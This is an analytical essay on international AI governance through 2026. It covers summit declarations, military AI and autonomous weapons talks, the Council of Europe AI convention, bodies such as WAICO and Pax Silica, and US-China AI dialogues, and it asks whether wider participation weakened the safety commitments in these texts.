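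The India summit's declaration includes the word "voluntary" ten times but does not mention "safety", "risk" or "human rights". In a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. Most of the rest is about sharing the benefits of AI, and the governments mostly just "take note" of frameworks and playbooks. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported objections to the lack of binding human rights safeguards. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that American support for the declaration, after the US refused to sign the one in Paris, was a sign that the agenda suited AI companies.

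There is little evidence that India cut out safety to win over the United States and the other newcomers. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version, so nobody removed the safety language in a last-minute bargain. That draft had already been revised, and an earlier version may have said more about safety. But India had organised the whole event around access and development, and it might have written much the same declaration for a smaller group.

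The American position is easier to understand. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, told the summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but suggests that Washington may still be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The British endorsement is more puzzling. Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement on the grounds that it did not deal properly with national security, yet the New Delhi declaration does not deal with national security at all. The reason Britain gave in Paris therefore looks incomplete at best.

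China endorsed the declaration, although a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described Chinese participation in the summit as "almost nonexistent". The summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. A government can evidently endorse such a declaration without taking much part in the discussion.

### Military AI from The Hague to A Coruña

At the military summits, by contrast, fewer governments endorsed the texts as they became more specific. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 80 governments took part, though the hosts did not invite Russia. About 60, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military use of AI. The call was not binding and mostly invited governments to develop their own policies.

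At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of more than 90 governments endorsed a more concrete "blueprint for action". Its most important principle was that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint and China did not, but two months later President Xi agreed to the same principle with President Biden. China's refusal to endorse the blueprint therefore did not show that it opposed this principle. It may have disliked some other part of the document, or preferred to make the promise directly to the Americans.

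At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed a list of 20 principles. These affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. The endorsement rate fell from about three-quarters in The Hague to two-thirds in Seoul and 41% in A Coruña.

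The stricter content was probably part of the reason. A UN researcher who advised on the process said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though these weren't binding. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments hesitate to sign anything. The text and the politics changed together, so it's hard to say how many endorsements were lost because of each.

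### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 deadline

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and decides by consensus. In 2019 the parties accepted principles under which humans remain responsible for the use of such weapons, but in 2021 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and that the United States preferred a non-binding text. The conference sent the subject back to its experts. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

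The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By that autumn the expert group had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but it had not decided whether the agreement would be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in November.

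The conference failed to agree on that. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that diplomats settled on a compromise after 4 a.m. on the last night. The experts now have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres's deadline will therefore pass without a treaty, or even a firm decision to negotiate one.

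Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because the governments had at least agreed to draft something. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which thought the governments had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions seem fair, since the United States and Russia are now committed to a process that might end in a binding protocol, but either can stop it in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

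About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). If all 100 were parties to the convention, they were well above the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority, the rule that the drafters of the mine ban used. So the consensus rule delayed the treaty. But a vote would not have brought in the opponents, some of which are leading developers of these weapons.

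The United States and Israel sided with Russia against several democracies in opposing a binding rule. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the opposition to major arms producers wanting fewer restrictions. A values test would have excluded Russia but kept the United States and Israel.

### The Council of Europe and private companies

The Council of Europe's convention, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only one of these texts written to be legally binding. The committee that negotiated it first met in April 2022 and included the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China and Russia did not take part. If shared values were enough to produce strict rules, this group should have been able to agree on them.

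Early drafts covered both public bodies and private companies. The United States, reportedly with support from Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, wanted the duties to apply only to public bodies unless a government chose otherwise. The EU wanted companies included, as in its own AI Act. American negotiators also reportedly asked for a drafting group open only to governments, which excluded civil society organisations that had been following the talks.

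Article 3 of the final text, adopted in May 2024, is a compromise. Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also "address" the risks from other companies, but each government declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore ratify the convention and rely largely on voluntary commitments from its AI developers, although it would have to explain how these served the convention's purpose.

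This is good evidence that admitting a state can weaken a text, because the disputed clause is known and the drafts changed in the direction that the United States wanted. However, the United States was an ally. Not all the gaps in the treaty can be blamed on outsiders either. The convention exempts national security activities, and the EU had made a similar exemption in its AI Act.

The flexible clause lets each government choose its own approach to companies, so it is closer to the pledges in the 2015 climate agreement than to the bargained commitments in Gilligan's model. The EU can still keep strict rules at home. It lost the power to require them of the United States, but a treaty without the United States would not have given it that power either.

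The United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European states signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. A country must also ratify the convention to be bound by it, and the Trump administration seems very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve ratification. The Europeans may therefore have accepted a weaker clause to secure American participation but obtained only a signature.

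### Did wider participation weaken the texts?

The table covers all of these negotiations and counts only states, not the EU or other organisations. For the Bletchley summit, time runs from its announcement; for later summits, from the previous summit in the same series; and for the convention and the weapons talks, from the first meeting.

| Text | States taking part / endorsing | US and China endorsed? | Main content on safety or control | Legal force | Time |
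|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 / 28 | Both | Warning of catastrophic harm, shared study of risks | None | 5 months |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | Unclear / 10 | US only | Tests of new models before release | None | 5 months |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 / 10 | US only | Cooperation on safety research | None | 6 months |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | At least 27 / 27 | US only | Plan to identify risk thresholds | None | 6 months |
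| Paris statement, 2025 | Over 100 / 58 | China only | General support for trust and safety | None | 9 months |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Over 100 / 90 | Both | Voluntary measures on security | None | 12 months |
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | About 80 / about 60 | Both | National policies on military AI | None | First in series |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Over 90 / about 60 | US only | Human control of nuclear decisions | None | 19 months |
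| A Coruña principles, 2026 | 85 / 35 | Neither | Human responsibility, testing, risk assessment | None | 17 months |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 57 / 9 on the first day | US only | Duties for public bodies, flexible for companies | Binding once ratified and in force | 25 months |
| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | 128 parties / no text yet | Not applicable | Elements of a possible agreement | Undecided | Over 12 years |

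In the civilian summit series, the texts endorsed by the most states are the weakest on safety. Ten states agreed on testing, 27 on a plan for thresholds, 58 only on general support for safety, and 90 on a text with no mention of safety. But the number of states also grew with each summit from Seoul in 2024 to New Delhi in 2026, so anything else that changed over that period could have produced the same pattern.

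Britain built its summit around extreme risks, France cared more about the economy and the public interest, and India wanted access for developing countries. The agenda grew with each new host, which left less room for safety however many governments attended. Britain also got a new government in July 2024, and the United States got one in January 2025. Vance's speech three weeks later broke clearly with the administration that had signed at Bletchley and Seoul.

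The signatory lists help separate these explanations from the effect of new members. Of the 28 countries that accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26, including the United States and China, also endorsed the much weaker New Delhi declaration two years later. (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions.) The newcomers may have objected to repeating the warning, but there is no public sign that they did, and most of them have no frontier developers to protect. The new American policy and the Indian agenda are enough to explain the weaker language.

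Comparing texts from the same summit removes some of these confounders, since the host and the governments in office are the same. At Bletchley the narrower group reached the more concrete agreement, as sceptics of inclusion would expect, but in Seoul the wider group did. Two pairs of texts are a small sample, and neither provides much evidence about China, which may not have had the chance to sign the Bletchley testing agreement.

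The A Coruña and New Delhi summits took place about two weeks apart. The United States and China would not endorse the 20 military principles at A Coruña, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since governments are more sensitive about their armed forces than about access to AI. But it is hard to believe that either would have endorsed the New Delhi text so easily if it had contained anything as specific as the military principles.

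The content of a summit text seems to decide who endorses it at least as much as the guest list decides the content. India wanted many endorsers and had a text that almost anyone could accept, while Spain proposed more specific principles and got fewer. Wide support would go with weak texts whichever way the influence ran, so the number of endorsers alone cannot show how much a host would lose by inviting a rival. China's presence at Bletchley did not prevent the strongest warning that any of the summits produced. The best-documented refusals and dilutions, in Paris and in the Council of Europe, came from the United States.

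The time needed to reach agreement depended more on whether the text was binding than on the number of states. India had 88 endorsements from countries and organisations just over a year after the Paris summit, whereas 57 states needed 25 months to write a binding convention. The parties to the weapons convention have spent 12 years without deciding whether their agreement should be binding. Governments can agree quickly on a text they are free to ignore. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit without renegotiating the text.

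## Standing AI bodies and their rules of entry

The founders of a standing body have to decide whom they are willing to work with for a long time, whereas a summit host can draw up a new guest list each year. Four arrangements that existed or were being formed by the end of 2026 have very different rules for who can join.

| Arrangement | Who may join | How it decides | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
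| Network of government AI evaluators | Governments the members invite | No formal procedure at its launch | In | Out |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 appointed experts; any UN member | The General Assembly appoints the experts; the dialogue makes no rules | Voted against the appointments | In |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Any state, if the council approves | Consensus, then two-thirds | Out, but invited | In |
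| Pax Silica | Partners acceptable to Washington | Led by the United States | In | Out |

### Fifteen instruments on one map

Guey and colleagues scored each instrument on three measures. The first runs from rights and safety (negative) to sovereignty and development (positive). The second is breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The third is formalization, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

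| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and panel | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
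| Bletchley summit | −1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD principles | −1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2 | 0.33 | 5 |

They conclude that only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine open membership with a tilt towards sovereignty and development, and that no established body does. This conclusion depends on the cutoff. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, has the same top score for development, and sits half a point below the Chinese initiative. A coder who scored it slightly higher on one principle would have grouped it with WAICO and the Chinese initiative.

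The wider tendency for open bodies to lean towards sovereignty and clubs towards rights is also weaker than it looks. Across all fifteen cases, the correlation between breadth and orientation is about 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Without the two Chinese documents it drops to about 0.26, which could easily arise by chance in thirteen cases. The fifteen are also not a random sample, because the team picked them from an earlier inventory of more than a hundred bodies to represent four blocs.

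We can infer little about safety from WAICO's score of +2. The three positive components can total at most 3, so its marks for rights and safety can total at most 1. It may have full marks for safety and none for rights.

Guey and colleagues' entry for the network of AI safety institutes looks wrong. They class the network as having a values test and give it three points for formalization, relying on an American fact sheet about its launch in November 2024. But *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written just before the launch, described a network with no formal procedure for judging eligibility or making decisions, no secretariat and no dedicated funding. On that description, it would score two points at most. The coders probably saw that the members were like-minded and recorded this as a rule. Because that mistake is easy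 to make, a second set of coders would be useful.

### The count of seven and 118

The United Nations report *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118, mostly poorer ones, took part in none. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It was the final report of an expert advisory body that the UN secretary-general set up in October 2023, and many writers on exclusion repeat its finding.

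The seven countries in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, which is unsurprising because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The 118 countries in none of them make up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members. Few of the 118 have anything close to a frontier developer, so their absence barely reduced coverage of those developers, but it left many governments with no say and a reason to welcome an alternative. The count of 118 is also becoming outdated. If 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at least 15 of them came from the 118, since only 75 had been in any of the seven initiatives.

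### The network of government evaluators

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most had a government institute that tests advanced AI systems. The institutes have since run joint tests, including some in several languages and some of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

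China has never been a member. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues set out the published arguments on both sides. The arguments for admitting China were that no country is immune to an AI-enabled cyberattack or biological weapon, that common testing standards are more useful if they cover every country near the frontier, that Beijing had shown some willingness to engage, and that a larger membership would bring money, staff and legitimacy.

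The arguments against admitting China concerned secrets more than values. Evaluators learn how a model is built and how to draw out its most dangerous abilities, and a rival could use either to improve its own systems. Some tests, such as those for help with cyberattacks, involve classified matters. Companies might stop giving an institute early access to their models if they knew it would share the results. Adan and colleagues added that existing members, especially the United States, might refuse to work with China.

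They proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would have an established institute, good cybersecurity, a vote and access to everything the network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material but would not vote. Observers, such as companies and universities, would help on particular projects. China's government could be an associate, or the network could leave it out and invite Chinese bodies, such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab or an institute at Tsinghua University, as observers. They favoured starting with short projects, because a collaboration that went badly would then end by itself.

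This is sensible, but another part of their paper weakens the case against admitting China. They advised the network not to share companies' sensitive information or early access to models among any of its members. Britain and the United States already had such access through their own agreements with companies and had little reason to pass it on. If the network follows that advice, admitting China would mainly put at risk the material that is easiest to share, such as definitions of an incident, lists of what to test for and testing software. The loss from excluding China would then be modest too, because a Chinese associate would gain access to little that matters.

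China might not accept a lower tier. By the proposed criteria it might well qualify as a core member, particularly since Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. To put it in a lower tier anyway, the existing members would have to say that their objection was political. Adan and colleagues cite Bletchley as a precedent for partial inclusion, but the precedent is ambiguous because China may itself have declined the testing agreement.

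### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN includes every government but limits what its AI bodies can do. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted rules for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both confined to non-military matters. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, seeking balance between regions and between men and women, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve.

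The nationality rule gives the United States and China at most four of the 40 seats, although they have nearly all the frontier developers. This would be a serious defect in a body that made rules, but it matters less in one that summarises research, because experts from any country can read the same papers. However, much of what is known about the most advanced systems is never published, and people who work near the developers are more likely to know it.

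The Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, in keeping with the wider American refusal of central control over AI. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts. Appointing individuals rather than admitting states therefore lets a body include experts from a country whose government opposes it, but it also means that nobody on the panel can commit Washington or Beijing to anything.

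The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Governments, companies and civil society groups can speak, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion. The dialogue cannot adopt rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither body can produce binding regulation and that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. He thinks this makes WAICO, whose output might be hard to ignore in the dialogue, more important.

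Chinese institutions describe WAICO and the UN as compatible. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors include several large Chinese companies, calls for a framework with the UN at its centre and counts WAICO among China's contributions to global governance. Guey and colleagues are less sure, because an organisation built around sovereignty and development could compete with a rights-based UN for the support of poorer states.

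### What the Shanghai agreement requires

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, gives the full list, with Russia counted as Asian. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms the eight states that signed two weeks later.

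| Region | Founders, 16 July | Signed 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
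| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Sytnik, a member of Russia's expert council on BRICS, writes in the commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority") that by 12 August the Chinese foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states.

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, according to Magliveras's article-by-article account. The council must still approve each application, so admission depends on the members' votes, and a third of them could probably shut out a state they disliked.

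Each member has one vote in the council, which can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. It tries for consensus first. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 of those 20 could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%.) Fewer than half the members could therefore bind the organisation when attendance is low. When all 29 vote, ten can block a decision.

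On paper, then, China has no veto and the other members can outvote it. Unlike an IAEA-style board, WAICO does not reserve seats for the most advanced states, and if the United States joined, it would have the same vote as Lesotho. China can accept equal voting because it expects the other members to be friendly to it. For the same reason, equal voting would give the United States little protection. China will also have some influence beyond its vote, because the headquarters are in Shanghai and the Chinese government is the treaty's depositary. Sytnik points out that an equal vote does not give members an equal role in preparing decisions, and that the agreement has no fixed rotation of offices between regions.

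The financing rules are also loose. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, but the council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals. The agreement does not cap a single donor's share or require a public register of gifts.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras worries that an organisation of three could act on the vote of a single member. That slightly overstates the danger, since with two members present a two-thirds majority requires both votes, though one could act alone if the other abstained. It is unclear whether the agreement had entered into force by early December. In November the Russian government accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия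 стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two dates.

The agreement contains very little about safety. The last of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI jointly and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its functions include matching supply with demand, training people, aligning national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of the functions that Magliveras lists obliges a member to test a model, report an incident or let in an inspector. Encouraging open-source development could make AI less safe where a model is dangerous. Members might agree on safety standards later, and Magliveras thinks they could make these binding without a new treaty. But the agreement has no standing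 body of independent experts to draft the standards and no compulsory way to settle disputes.

We can't yet learn from WAICO whether wide membership weakens safety rules. China devised the project alone and proposed an organisation about access and development, which largely attracted states that wanted both. Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system. Environmental treaties that offered assistance also attracted many more poor countries, and China's offers are probably having the same effect.

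### Three predictions

Guey and colleagues scored WAICO in June 2026 from statements of intent, a month before the signing. They gave it a formalization score of 1, which is now out of date because the signed agreement provides for all five features they count. They also published three predictions.

As expected, there is no values test, and the members come mainly from developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out. Apparently only nine of the first 37 signatories had been in any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisers examined: Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. The other 28 were among the 118 countries that had been in none of them.

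The third prediction was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed to human rights and shared democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. The partnership has 44 member countries, a little under a quarter of the world's states, so 29 founding members drawn at random from all states would have included six or seven of them. Three is fewer, as predicted, but the team never said how many would count as "little overlap". Serbia has also played a major part in the partnership, having chaired it.

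### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica at the end of 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips, and to reduce dependence on China. The European Commission has signed up on behalf of the EU, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain agreement, in November 2026.

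Pax Silica is a like-minded club, but it has no values test for entry. Its members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which joined in June 2026, and none of the three is a democracy. The partners all have something to contribute, such as chip factories, ores, energy or capital, and are willing to side with Washington on supply. Pax Silica isn't a safety body, and nothing it covers would make a model less dangerous, though controls on theft may keep a powerful model from people who would use it carelessly.

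Pax Silica may force governments to choose between it and the competing Chinese system. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning to partners that they could lose their place if they join both. The warning is only a draft, with no procedure for carrying it out, and she is writing for a Russian readership that would welcome such a report. Kazakhstan has joined both, so it will probably be the first to find out how serious the warning is. Singapore, another Pax Silica partner, was still considering China's invitation to WAICO, and Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer there.

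### States with a foot in both camps

If membership split cleanly, with no state in both a Western-led body and WAICO, one could reasonably speak of closed blocs. It doesn't.

| Signatory of the WAICO agreement | Also in |
|---|---|
| Kenya | Network of AI evaluators |
| Georgia | Council of Europe AI convention (signed) |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica |
| Brazil, Senegal, Serbia | Global Partnership on AI |

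At least six of the 37 named signatories therefore also belong to another body. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed the WAICO agreement. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates did not, and India and the Emirates are in Pax Silica. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, which may explain its absence better than any preference for the American side.

These overlaps show that the rules allow dual membership and that a fair number of governments want it. They add little coverage, because no state on the list is home to a leading frontier developer, and the two states that matter most, the United States and China, sit together only in the UN. A government in both camps could pass on what it learns. Kenya, for example, might bring the network's testing methods to Shanghai. The network's other members might welcome this if the methods are public, but might start withholding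 information from Kenya if they are not.

Signing is also easy while little depends on it. Many of the WAICO signatories had not finished ratifying by the autumn, and few governments have yet had to give anything up to belong to both sides. The overlap in membership would be much stronger evidence if it survived an American ultimatum.

### For and against a values test

The best argument for a values test is that much of AI governance concerns what governments do to their own people. A state can use AI to watch dissidents and censor what they read. A body that writes common standards with such a state may end up approving those uses, or at least making them look normal. WAICO's restriction to civilian AI doesn't prevent this, since police surveillance is usually classed as civilian. Its founders include Belarus and Myanmar. The preamble to the AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024)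 refers to cooperation with other states that share the Council's values, and a government with no intention of protecting human rights would not belong in that convention.

Even in that setting, a test at the door gives only weak assurance. Georgia signed the convention on the day it opened, in September 2024. That November, after a disputed election, the European Parliament refused to recognise the result and called for a new vote. Georgia remained on the list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and went on to sign the WAICO agreement. Since it has only signed the convention and not ratified it, the other parties have little hold over it. (Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified, but the database records that the EU did so on 15 May 2026.)

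The argument is even weaker for a body meant to prevent accidents. The evaluators' objections to China concerned leaks and national security, and a democracy with poor cybersecurity raises some of the same problems. Adan and colleagues would admit AI companies as observers only if they kept the safety promises they made at the White House and in Seoul. Founders could set similar conditions for governments, such as protecting shared material and reporting serious incidents, so that countries would be excluded because of the dangers they pose and not their form of government.

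The other argument against values tests is that excluded states build rival bodies. Political scientists call this competitive regime creation, and Guey and colleagues classify WAICO as an example. The argument has some merit. China was outside the Global Partnership, the G7 process and the evaluators' network, and the coders did not rate development as the central concern of any of the eight Western and like-minded instruments, which left Beijing free to take up the subject.

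But exclusion can't be the whole explanation. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, after it had been invited to Bletchley and before the evaluators' network existed. It had already wanted for years to write rules for AI instead of accepting other people's. And Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Kenya signed the WAICO agreement although Western-led bodies had admitted them. Admitting China to the network would probably not have stopped it from founding its own organisation. That organisation might have had fewer members if richer states had earlier offered the 118 something they wanted, which has more to do with money and training than with values tests.

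The strongest pressure to choose sides comes from Pax Silica, which has no values test. The Western bodies that refer to democracy and human rights have apparently not threatened to expel anyone for signing in Shanghai. Abolishing values tests would therefore do little to stop the division into blocs while governments use supply chains to enforce it.

China continues to invite its rivals to join WAICO. In November 2026 its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, and Zerkalo.az relayed a report that Beijing had made the same offer to the European Commission. China risked little by making these offers. Washington was very unlikely to accept, and an organisation open to "states" would have to decide whether the EU is eligible for more than observer status. If either did join, it would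 have one vote among about forty in a body that so far requires nothing of its members on safety.

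## Talks between the United States and China

Outside the UN, none of the main standing AI bodies includes both the United States and China, so most of their cooperation on AI safety has gone through direct talks. An agreement between them needs only two governments' consent, and nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in 2024, and their presidents met three times in 2026. It is hard to tell what the talks have achieved, because officials on one side often described an agreement that the other side did not confirm, and some of what both governments confirmed had still not started months later.

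### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

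In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists the affirmation among the signs that Beijing is willing to cooperate. Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse the blueprint from the military summit in Seoul, which contained the same principle. The Lima affirmation is the best example so far of the two rivals agreeing on something that they had not both endorsed at a larger meeting.

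The promise was also easy to make, because the United States had already adopted the principle with Britain and France in 2022, and China is not known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. The statement set up no checks and covered only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to warn of incoming missiles or recommend a response.

### Beijing: an agreement that only China mentioned

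Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after its publication, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments' accounts of the summit differed on more than AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. The AI dialogue, which only the Chinese side had reported, went ahead in September, so the Chinese report was accurate. The White House had probably just preferred to advertise its trade deals. Nobody could have known this in May, when a cautious reader might have dismissed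 the dialogue as a Chinese exaggeration because the two accounts differed.

### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue is led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

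At the end of Xi's state visit that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both agreements in almost the same words. The governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", while a Chinese spokesperson, quoted by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, said only that China respected the American wording.

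Neither government defined an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* cites several people familiar with the discussions who said the channel was still not working in mid-November. They did not explain the delay. Until the channel opens, the two governments have to rely on direct contact between senior officials, which they could have used without an agreement.

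The governments planned to hold a second session of the dialogue by the end of November. It is unclear whether they did, or whether they counted the discussions around the Shenzhen summit as that session.

Having trade officials run the dialogue has advantages. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable relationship, whereas the first dialogue, which diplomats and science officials ran, lapsed. But the arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip sales, a kind of linkage the Palme Commission advised governments to avoid in arms negotiations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials responsible for warning each other about AI incidents will also be fighting over trade.

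### Shenzhen: what the two presidents are said to have agreed

American officials gave different impressions of how much to expect from the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the talks technical and "still a work in progress", and said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

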